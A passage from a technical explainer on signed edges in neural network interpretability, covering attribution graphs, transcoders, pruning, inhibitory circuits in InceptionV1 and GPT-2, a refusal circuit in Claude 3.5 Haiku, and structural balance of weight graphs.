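| slope | −1 | −1 | |
| slope times value | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| integrated gradients | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The output is 0.2 higher at (0.9, 0.9) than at (0, 0). Along the line between them, the slope with respect to each input is +1 for the first five-ninths of the way and −1 for the remaining four-ninths. The slope therefore averages +1/9, and multiplying it by the input's change of 0.9 gives 0.1 for each input.

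But the sign depends on the reference. If the line starts at (0.6, 0.6), the slope is −1 all the way and each input contributes −0.3. These contributions are also correct, because they add up to the output's fall from 0.8 to 0.2. An edge computed with integrated gradients therefore needs a label that gives both its reference and its input. The method also takes more computation, because software approximates the average slope by computing the slope at multiple points along the line, with a backward pass for each.

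### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor nodes. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead use learned features as nodes and compute the edges by a procedure that is exact under stated conditions. They call the result an attribution graph, and each graph explains one output on one prompt.

The first step is to train a transcoder, a separate model trained to approximate the outputs of the original model's feedforward layers. It computes feature activations a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x) from the residual stream x. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder approximates the feedforward layer's output as W_dec · a. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the stream. Training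 minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When they replaced the 18-layer model's feedforward layers with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They had removed the easiest predictions from this test set.

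The substitute agrees with the original model only half the time, which is too unreliable for explaining a particular output, so the second step corrects it for the prompt being studied. The software computes the difference between each feedforward layer's true output and the transcoder's approximation, then adds it back as a constant. The corrected model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones and which nobody can interpret. On one prompt, a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

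In the third step, the software freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. These weights and denominators are the sources of sign reversals discussed earlier. Once they are frozen, the only operations between one feature's output and another feature's input are additions and multiplications by constants.

The fourth step computes the edges. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is

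A(s → t) = a_s · d_sᵀ · J · e_t,

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, d_s is its decoder vector, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and J is the Jacobian of the frozen model between the place where s writes and the place where t reads. (J is transposed here, as a backward pass computes it.) With a cross-layer transcoder, the formula is a sum over all the layers that s writes to before t reads. J is itself a sum over routes through the model. At each layer, a route either continues along the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. For edges from error nodes and from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the node's own vector takes the place of a_s · d_s.

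*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how software computes these edges. The software places stop-gradients on the attention weights, the denominators and all the feature activations. It then inserts e_t as a gradient where t reads from the stream, and runs one backward pass. The edge from each earlier source to t is the dot product of the gradient arriving at that source and the source's output vector, so a single pass gives all the edges into t. For an output token, the software starts from the token's unembedding vector (the direction in the stream that raises its logit) minus the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary. A positive edge to a token therefore means that the source raises the token's logit relative to the average logit, and a source that raises every logit equally has no edge to any token.

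Computing a graph takes one backward pass per target, so the compute required is proportional to the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen limit the graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Computing it then takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Training the transcoder takes far longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

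Per-layer transcoders have fewer parameters than a cross-layer transcoder and can produce the same kind of graph, but with different edges. On one prompt asking for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated one another in a chain of seven steps, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides a loop-like pattern in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The original model may compute its answer that way.

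### One edge in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and all the frozen denominators equal 1. Feature s has activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 2). Feature t, in a later layer at the same token, has encoder vector (1, −1).

The decoder vector passes along the residual stream unchanged, and its dot product with the encoder vector is 1 · 1 + 2 · (−1) = −1. Suppose there is also one attention head between the two layers. It gives this token an attention weight of 0.5 on itself, and its matrix turns (1, 2) into (6, 3). The dot product of (6, 3) with the encoder vector is 3, and the attention weight halves it to +1.5. Adding the two routes gives a slope of −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. Multiplying this slope by the activation of s, which is 3, gives the edge, 3 · 0.5 = +1.5.

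On another prompt, the head might give the token an attention weight of only 0.2. The route through attention would then contribute +0.6, the slope would be −0.4, and the edge would be −1.2 at the same activation. The edge's sign would reverse even though both features, their vectors and the head's matrix are the same.

The −1 from the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the source's decoder vector, or with the sum of the source's decoder vectors if the source writes to several layers, so computing it requires no backward pass. Virtual weights would give a single signed graph for all inputs, but because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that never interact. Even among the largest positive virtual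 weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

Keeping only the pairs of features that are active together would remove the most effective inhibitory edges, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

### What "exact" means here

In the frozen model, the direct path from one feature's output to another's input is linear, so a feature's pre-activation (its total input) is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus any bias. Suppose that feature t in the example receives +0.8 from a token embedding and −0.3 from an error node, in addition to the 1.5 from s. Its pre-activation is then 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.0. Because of this linearity, the edge also gives the correct direct effect of a large change. Setting s to zero lowers the pre-activation of t by 1.5, to 0.5.

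The edges are exact for the sum that arrives at each feature, but the threshold applied to that sum is nonlinear. If t's JumpReLU threshold is 0.7, a pre-activation of 0.5 switches t off, so its activation falls from 2.0 to 0 instead of to 0.5.

JumpReLU never returns a negative number, so multiplying by the source's activation cannot change the sign of an edge between features. Attribution graphs therefore avoid the conflict between slopes and contributions that arose with p2. A positive edge means both that the source is currently raising the target and that raising the source further would raise the target more, but only when the source is a feature. An error node or a token embedding is a fixed vector with no separate scale, so its edge describes a contribution, and has a slope only if we imagine scaling the whole vector.

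When edges are chained into a path, multiplying A(s → t) by A(t → u) gives the wrong magnitude because it counts the activation of t twice. As long as t stays active, the contribution of s to u through t is A(s → t) times the slope from t to u. Both products have the same sign because active features have positive activations.

Being exact within the frozen model also doesn't guarantee that the edges are accurate for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Interventions can test whether the edges predict what happens in the original model, and a later section covers them.

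Freezing removes some influences from the graph, most importantly those on attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has positive edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Probably an attention head attends to a word that previously followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option.

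Adding these influences is difficult because the sign of each token's influence on an attention score depends on the other token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing each score to pairs of features, one from each token. An edge would then run from a pair to a score and would be positive if the pair increased attention. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

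Frozen denominators cause a smaller omission, since the graph loses the cross-influences between coordinates described earlier.

The graph also omits complete inhibition, because it includes only active features. If one feature fully suppresses another, the suppressed feature has zero activation, so neither it nor the inhibitory edge appears, although weaker or partial inhibition can. Ameisen and colleagues look for suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts. If a feature is active on a prompt about an invented person but inactive on one about a famous person, it may have been suppressed on the second, and they can add it to that prompt's graph by hand. This only works if the researcher has already thought of a suitable contrast.

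### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through intermediate nodes.

It first replaces every edge with its absolute value and divides by the total arriving at the target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence along all paths is

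T = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, N² covers paths of two edges, N³ paths of three, and so on. Each node's score is its influence on the output tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens. The method ranks the nodes by score and keeps those at the top that together account for about 80% of the total. It then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The thresholds are a matter of choice. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, a node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a threshold of 95% left 236.

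The absolute values mean that inhibitory and activating edges compete for space on equal terms, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep whatever matters. But a high score does not reveal the direction of the effect, or even whether there is a net effect at all. Take a small graph in which feature s is the only input to features p and q. Feature p contributes +3 to an output token's logit and q contributes −2:

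| | score | share of all scores | effect on the logit of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1.0 | 50% | −1 |
| p | 0.6 | 30% | −3 |
| q | 0.4 | 20% | +2 |

The nodes s and p account for exactly 80% of the total, so the default threshold removes q. This leaves a chain from s through p to the logit, with a contribution of +3 at the end. A reader would expect removing s to lower the logit by 3, but it would lower it by only 1. If q contributed −3 instead of −2, s would still have the highest possible score, even though removing s would not change the logit.

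Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this example, q would then score zero, and inhibition would not be counted. Dividing by the signed total would preserve the signs, giving p a share of 3 and q a share of −2, but these shares grow without limit as the positive and negative inputs come closer to cancelling out.

A better check is to apply the chain rule by putting the signed slopes, instead of the absolute shares, into the series for T. This gives the signed total influence of every node on every other, which is valid as long as no feature crosses its threshold. An analyst could use absolute scores to decide which nodes to keep and report the signed influence next to each one. The published pseudocode uses normalised absolute values throughout, so anyone building on it must recover the signs from the original graph.

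Other groups prune differently. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, use pruning thresholds of 80% for features and 95% for edges. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, remove all edges with absolute values below a small cutoff. This rule is simpler, but it ignores downstream effects, so it can keep a strong edge to a feature that barely affects the output.

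After pruning, researchers usually merge similar features into groups by hand. An edge between two groups combines many edges between their members, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Ameisen and colleagues say they generally want the members of a group to affect later nodes with the same sign. But they form the groups by judgement, so a reader who cares about signs may want to check the individual edges.

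### Tools and other models

Most published attribution graphs of open models come from the library *circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen released in 2025. It takes a model and its transcoders and computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and output logit. It displays the graph in a browser and lets users set features to chosen values. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version.

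The library needs trained transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for training cross-layer ones. Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Their software then passes the trained transcoder to circuit-tracer, which computes the edges. Both Draye and colleagues and Harrasse and colleagues write the edge formula without a separate factor for the source's activation. Taken literally, the formula gives a slope rather than a contribution. For features, the two have the same sign but different sizes, so pruning may keep different edges.

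Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, a model that accepts images as well as text. A separate vision encoder converts each image into 256 visual tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders only for the language model's 34 layers, so their signed graphs begin at the visual tokens. To find which part of an image a token represents, they average the attention matrices of the vision encoder's last layers over selected heads, multiply these matrices together, and plot the result as a heat map. Attention weights are never negative, so the map shows which regions received attention but not whether those regions activate or inhibit a feature.

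The target can also be the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, by measuring how far a model's activations point in a certain direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses this score in place of a logit, so a positive edge means that a feature makes the concept more detectable. This is useful when a model represents a concept that does not appear in its output. In the paper's example, a report about harassment includes a toxic quotation, after which the model predicts the harmless word "removed". The probe's labelled training examples determine which end of its direction counts as toxic, so the signs of edges into the probe do not depend on an arbitrary choice of orientation.

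Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and running the same network many times, removing a little noise at each step. Each run has a different input and so needs its own graph. A path from a feature in an early run to the finished image passes through all the later runs, so its sign depends on edges in all of those runs' graphs.

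## What have signed edges explained about particular computations?

Negative edges are most useful for explaining why something does not happen. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha, et al., 2024) gives the example of a unit that detects bananas but does not respond to duck bills. A duck's bill can also be yellow and curved, so a unit that only added up evidence for those features would respond to both. The unit's activating edges alone would not explain why it responds only to the banana. The best-studied cases of this kind come from image classifiers and language models, and researchers have tested the negative edges much more directly in some of them than in others.

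### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 whose neurons use ReLU. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its individual channels and the weights between them. In layer mixed3b, they found a family of channels that detect curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. These curve detectors get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers.

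A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights follow the curve, so the later detector collects evidence from every point along it. If they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

The negative weights may explain a difference between the two layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, measured how the channels respond as a curve rotates. The early detectors respond most strongly at their preferred orientation, but they also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The later detectors have no echoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early detector has an activation of 10 for its preferred curve and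 2 for the opposite one. A later detector has a weight of +1 from the early detector that shares its orientation and −1 from the opposite one:

| | same orientation | opposite orientation | sum | sum without the negative edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferred curve | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| opposite curve | 2 | 10 | −8 | 2 |

ReLU turns −8 into 0, so the echo disappears. With only the positive edge, the later detector would inherit it.

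The behavior of channel 3b:379 fits this account. It is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and its average sum before the ReLU is about −200. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the channel's activations. The images with the highest activations mostly showed curves in the preferred orientation. Sums near zero came mainly from straight lines and images without curves, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Misoriented curves therefore lower the sum more than the absence of a curve does, as expected from the negative weights.

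To check their understanding, the same researchers built curve detectors from scratch. *Zoom In* describes setting all the weights by hand, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the result with InceptionV1. The artificial detectors responded much like InceptionV1's own across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the proposed wiring is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence about how much the negative weights contribute in InceptionV1, which one could measure by removing them from that network and looking for echoes. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

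The signs in this circuit also depend on a simplification. The connection between the two layers passes through an intermediate layer with fewer channels and its own ReLU. Olah and colleagues ignore that ReLU and multiply the weights into the intermediate layer by the weights out of it. A negative result can be the sum of a positive route through one intermediate channel and a stronger negative route through another. On an image that leaves the negative route's channel inactive, the early detector would then activate the later one.

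An activating edge can also belong to an inhibitory mechanism. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, but the reason is unsettled. One hypothesis in *Curve Detectors* is that excitation from units that detect perpendicular lines helps distinguish a single curve from a repeating texture of parallel lines, because parallel lines inhibit those units. The path from the parallel lines to the curve detector would then be inhibitory, since it has one positive and one negative edge. The inhibition would be limited because the intermediate unit's activation cannot fall below zero. The response to perpendicular lines would be a side effect.

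Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways in higher layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. The negative edges between the pathways suggest that the network keeps the two views apart before combining them. Without their signs, the same edges would suggest that it blends the views. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to exclusive-or. They left testing it by editing its weights for later work, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the curve detectors.

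Inhibition can also make a unit selective for size. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes compact networks that model individual neurons in the visual system. In the model of a dot-detecting neuron, four filters respond to corner-like curvature at the edge of a dot and excite the output, while two filters respond to long continuous edges and inhibit it. A small dot activates all four excitatory filters and causes little inhibition. A large dot spreads out the excitation and activates the inhibitory filters. The conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* more generally disputes explanations that treat a unit only as a combination of part detectors, such as a rabbit detector made up of detectors for legs, ears and eyes.

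### Images that excite and inhibit at once

The images that minimise 3b:379 are easy to interpret because they show opposing curves. Hamblin and colleagues give two reasons why studying inhibition this way often fails for other units. The first is that, after a ReLU, later layers receive the same value whether a unit's sum is −1 or −100. Making the sum very negative therefore does not help the network, and the image that does so may not reveal what the negative weights are for. The second is that people often can't make sense of minimising images.

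Hamblin and colleagues tested this second point with 48 participants and 15 features from each of three layers of InceptionV1. For each feature, participants saw six images that strongly activated it, then picked from nine new images the one that activated it most and the one that activated it least. They were good at finding the most activating image in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the least activating image in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, this image often looks like the most activating image with its colors reversed.

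Hamblin and colleagues propose studying maximally tense images instead, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. To find them, they compute the signed contributions of an earlier layer to the unit. E⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and E⁻ is the size of the sum of the negative ones. The unit's value before the ReLU is then roughly E⁺ − E⁻. Some invented values show why tense images are informative:

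| image | E⁺ | E⁻ | value before ReLU | output | output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| most exciting | 90 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| most inhibiting | 5 | 95 | −90 | 0 | 5 |
| tense | 90 | 95 | −5 | 0 | 90 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the inhibition barely changes the output for the image with the most negative sum, because there was little excitation to cancel. For the tense image, excitation and inhibition are both strong, so removing the inhibition produces a strong response where there was none.

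The method needs E⁺ − E⁻ to track the unit's real value. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 randomly chosen class scores in several classifiers. The correlation was nearly perfect for contributions from most intermediate layers, but much worse for contributions from the pixels or in networks with batch normalisation.

The tense images for 3b:379 were of two kinds. In some, a curve in the preferred orientation excited the channel while an opposing curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues had inferred from the weights. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place in the image through different channels, and Hamblin and colleagues found these images harder to interpret.

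To make such images easier to read, they used optimisation to generate one image from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones. In a check on 20 channels in each of five layers, the positive images raised the target channel's activation and the negative images lowered it. The signs were therefore right for the contributions as a whole, but the check did not test individual edges.

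The exclusive-or network from earlier also has a maximally tense input, (1, 1), where the contributions of h1 and h2 cancel. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute six exclusive-or functions at once. With 12 hidden units, an output received both excitation and inhibition only when its two inputs were both on, as it should. With fewer hidden units, outputs also received excitation and inhibition from unrelated inputs.

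The cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features' directions overlap. Suppose two neurons, n1 and n2, represent three features. Feature A sets n1 to 1, B sets n2 to 1, and C sets both to 0.7. A later unit that should detect only A can compute ReLU(n1 − n2):

| feature present | n1 | n2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
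| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inhibitory edge from n2 to the detector cancels the 0.7 that C sends through n1. Someone who had labelled n2 as a detector for B would wrongly conclude that the network treats B as evidence against A. B needs no inhibition, because it would not activate the detector on its own. As the last row shows, the edge also makes the detector miss A when B is present. Superposition works as long as the features rarely occur together. Hamblin and colleagues likewise found that their compressed networks' errors increased with the number of active features.

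Larger networks seem to do this as well. Olah and colleagues found a channel in InceptionV1 that detects cars and passes this information to several channels in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. A negative edge from one of these "dog" channels could therefore relate to cars. Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of superposition by comparing 20 random channels in each layer. In deeper layers, different channels increasingly shared the images with the largest positive and negative contributions, although the images that most activated each channel were almost all different. Some images ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 channels, and they tended to show one clear object, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. It is unlikely to be useful for the same dog to excite and inhibit so many channels, so interference is a more natural explanation, though the overlap doesn't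 prove it.

Using learned features as nodes should reduce the problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features, to the network's early layers. The autoencoders learned additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations the neurons covered, and they split some neurons with several unrelated meanings into more specific features. The original curve circuit was therefore missing some nodes, even though InceptionV1's curve detectors are among the most carefully studied units in any network.

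### Heads that suppress a repeated word

In language models, the clearest inhibitory edges run from attention heads to output words. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, correctly predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads near the end of the network, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, while two others, called negative name movers, attend to it and lower its logit.

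The units here are head outputs measured along the direction that raises a particular name's logit, so the sign of an edge has a fixed meaning. An unsigned graph would show name movers and negative name movers reading the same name and writing to the same logit, and a reader would probably count them all as contributing to the right answer. Wang and colleagues confirmed the difference by replacing a head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a sentence with other names. This made the model favor "Mary" less when the head was a name mover and more when it was a negative name mover. They could only guess why a trained model would have heads that lower the correct answer's logit, suggesting that the heads might hedge the prediction and so limit the loss when the model is wrong.

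In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found a better explanation by studying one of the two heads on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" because that word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, the head suppresses a word if earlier layers predict it and it appears earlier in the text.

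In a signed influence graph, the prediction of "love" reaches the output by two paths. The residual stream carries it there directly, which is a positive path. The prediction also increases the head's attention to the earlier "love", which lowers the logit of "love", so this path is negative. The head lowers the logit more when the prediction is stronger. If the earlier layers raise the logit by 5 and the head responds by lowering it by 2, the net effect is +3.

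The negative path exists only if the word appeared earlier in the text, because otherwise the head has no copy to attend to. A single signed edge from the prediction to the logit can't represent this condition. An attribution graph could show the earlier "love" inhibiting the output "love", but because it holds attention fixed, it couldn't show that the model's own prediction had directed attention there.

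McDougall and colleagues tested the account by replacing the head with a restricted version. It could attend only to words that the earlier layers already predicted, and it could affect the output only by lowering the logits of the words it attended to. This version reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, which would show that the head has an effect but not what the head does. The remaining 23% could come from other functions of the head, or from the restriction only crudely separating suppression from everything else.

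Copy suppression also explains why the head looked counterproductive in the task with names. The right answer in that task is always a word that has already appeared, so a head that suppresses repetition lowers that word's score. In ordinary text, a word the model is about to repeat is often wrong. The label "negative name mover" accurately described the head's effect on one kind of sentence but was too narrow to describe its function. Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments, because removing a name mover leaves the negative heads with less to suppress.

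### Familiar names and the default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer a question. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it can't find any record of Michael Batkin, an invented person, when asked the same about him.

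The model seems to decline questions by default, not only when it detects an unfamiliar name. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for unfamiliar names activate a group of features labelled "can't answer", but so do features that merely mark the text as a conversation with an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, another group, labelled "known answer", inhibits the "can't answer" features, and the model can respond.

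The path from "Michael Jordan" to refusal has three edges, and only the middle one is negative. "Michael Jordan" activates "known answer", which inhibits "can't answer". Without that inhibition, "can't answer" would raise the logits of words that begin a refusal. If the graph had no signs, it would show familiar names connected to refusal, and a reader might conclude that the model tends to refuse questions about famous people. A graph for the Jordan prompt alone might omit the suppressed features, but comparing it with the Batkin prompt reveals them.

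Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features' activations. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model answered that he played chess instead of declining. Suppressing either the "unknown name" features or the "can't answer" features had a similar effect. The model had no fact about Batkin, so these results are consistent with the interventions removing a barrier to answering.

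These experiments test different edges, however. Suppressing the "can't answer" features shows that they promote declining, which is evidence for a positive edge. Only activating the "known answer" features directly tests the negative edge. Even then, those features might instead raise the logits of sports directly or act through features that the graph omits. One could check this by activating the "known answer" features while holding the "can't answer" features at their usual values. If the model went back to declining, the effect would run mainly through the inhibitory edge.

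Hanna and Ameisen ran an experiment of this type on activating edges, to study how Qwen-3 models choose "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Features that represent "accountant" are active before the model writes the article. Multiplying their activations by five made the model much more likely to choose "an" in cases where it had failed to. With all other features frozen, the effect was much weaker, and the multiplication lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The "accountant" features therefore act largely through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an", which agrees with the graph. The same design would work for an inhibitory edge.

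The refusal circuit can also explain one kind of false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. If so, the label "known answer" is misleading, because the features respond to a familiar name whether or not the model can recall the answer.

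### How much depends on the labels

In all these cases, the sign changes the explanation. It separates heads that promote a name from heads that suppress it, and it reverses the apparent relation between famous names and refusal. But a negative sign only means that one unit lowers another. Claims such as "opposing curves suppress curve detectors" or "familiarity suppresses refusal" also depend on what each unit represents, and the evidence for that is stronger in some cases than in others.

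The explanation of copy suppression depends least on labels, because the head acts on the logits of particular words and nobody has to decide what the target means. The label "curve detector" needs more support, but researchers can test it by drawing curves of any orientation and measuring the response. Even so, *Curve Detectors* attributes only about 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379 to images that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves. He and his colleagues attribute much of the rest to noise and to faint curves that he had missed. The refusal circuit relies most on labels. People named its features from the texts on which they were active, and the Karpathy example suggests that at least one name was too generous.

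Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested labels on a large scale. They generated attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To identify what a feature represents, they recorded the words on which it was most active across four or five related prompts. Fixed rules then sorted the features into groups with names like "Texas" or "Say (Austin)". In the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

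Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups could redirect the model's answer. For each pair of states, they suppressed the features labelled for one state and amplified those labelled for the other. Across 2,450 pairs, this produced the second state's capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen by their influence in the graph. The method was about as successful for questions about who wrote a book (77.8%), but much less so for founders of companies (41.7%) and first names of painters (18.9%). For each pair, they tried several combinations of groups and amplification strengths and kept the best one, and they did the same for the controls.

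The labels pick out features that matter for the answer, but the swaps don't test inhibitory edges, because each swap suppresses and amplifies many features together. The naming rules could also hide inhibition. A feature from the later layers is named "Say (Austin)" if it is most active on small words such as "is" just before "Austin". That pattern shows when the feature is active, but not whether it raises or lowers the logit of "Austin". A feature that lowered the logit there, as the negative name movers do with names, would get the same label as one that raised it. A swap could still succeed with a mislabeled feature in the group, because the other features could outweigh it. Computing the sign of each feature's effect on the logit before naming it would be a simple safeguard.

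Other methods discard negative edges before anyone examines them. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how image models recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face with flames. Its method traces only edges with positive contributions from the concept's score back to the image, and measures each node's importance as its share of this positive flow. The resulting circuit can show that features for fire support "angry", but not whether they inhibit a competing concept such as "cozy", or whether a smile in the icon would have cancelled their effect.

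The feature names in this work also depend on the image. GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI language model, lists the objects and colors visible in each icon, and Ding and colleagues correlate these lists with each feature's activations over many icons. For a particular icon, they drop any name that is not in its list. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would be called "red" in an icon that contains red but no circle. This makes each circuit easier to read, but if the feature inhibits something, the same inhibitory edge would appear to come from "red" in one icon and from "circle" in another.

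Of the 2026 work, Dam and Gopalakrishnan's retraining of Qwen2.5-0.5B without the negative side of SiLU comes closest to a direct test of inhibition. The experiment needed no labels, but it applied to whole layers at once, so it could not show which concept inhibits which.

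## What do the signs show about a network as a whole?

The circuits in the previous section have a handful of edges each, while an image classifier can have billions. Nobody can inspect them all, but researchers can measure how much the routes between units agree in sign. The more the routes agree, the more researchers can predict from the signs alone.

### Balance and sign flips

Structural balance, defined earlier by comparing paths, can also be checked using cycles. A graph is balanced exactly when every cycle, ignoring the direction of the arrows, has an even number of negative edges. Equivalently, the nodes can be split into two groups, with only positive edges inside each group and only negative edges between them. The exclusive-or network has one cycle, from s through h1 to y and back through h2. Three of the cycle's edges are positive and one is negative, so the graph is unbalanced.

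Some negative edges only reflect how we orient the nodes, since reversing a node flips the sign of every edge into and out of it. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. Let A be the matrix of weights, let s_i be −1 for each node we reverse and +1 for the others, and let S be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The reversal turns A into SAS, whose entries are s_i · A_ij · s_j. Cycles keep their signs, as do paths through a reversed node.

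A graph is balanced exactly when some choice of S leaves no negative entry in SAS. This means that relabelling can remove all the inhibition from a balanced graph, but not from an unbalanced one.

### Monotone networks

Balance guarantees a kind of predictability called monotonicity. The right-hand side of z = f(Az + b) is a map from the current values of all the units to new values. The map is monotone for a choice of signs s if, whenever each unit's current value stays the same or moves in its direction s_i, each unit's new value does too. If every s_i is +1, raising one unit never lowers another.

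Wendin and colleagues prove that if no activation function ever slopes downward, this map is monotone for some s exactly when the graph of A is balanced. Their proof uses the fact that a differentiable map with Jacobian F(z) is monotone for s exactly when S · F(z) · S has no negative entry at any z. By the sign lemma, each row of F(z) is a row of A multiplied by a slope that is zero or positive, so if SAS has no negative entry, neither does S · F(z) · S. Conversely, every edge is active at some z, because z can be any combination of unit values, including those the network never produces. A negative entry in SAS would therefore also appear in S · F(z) · S at some z.

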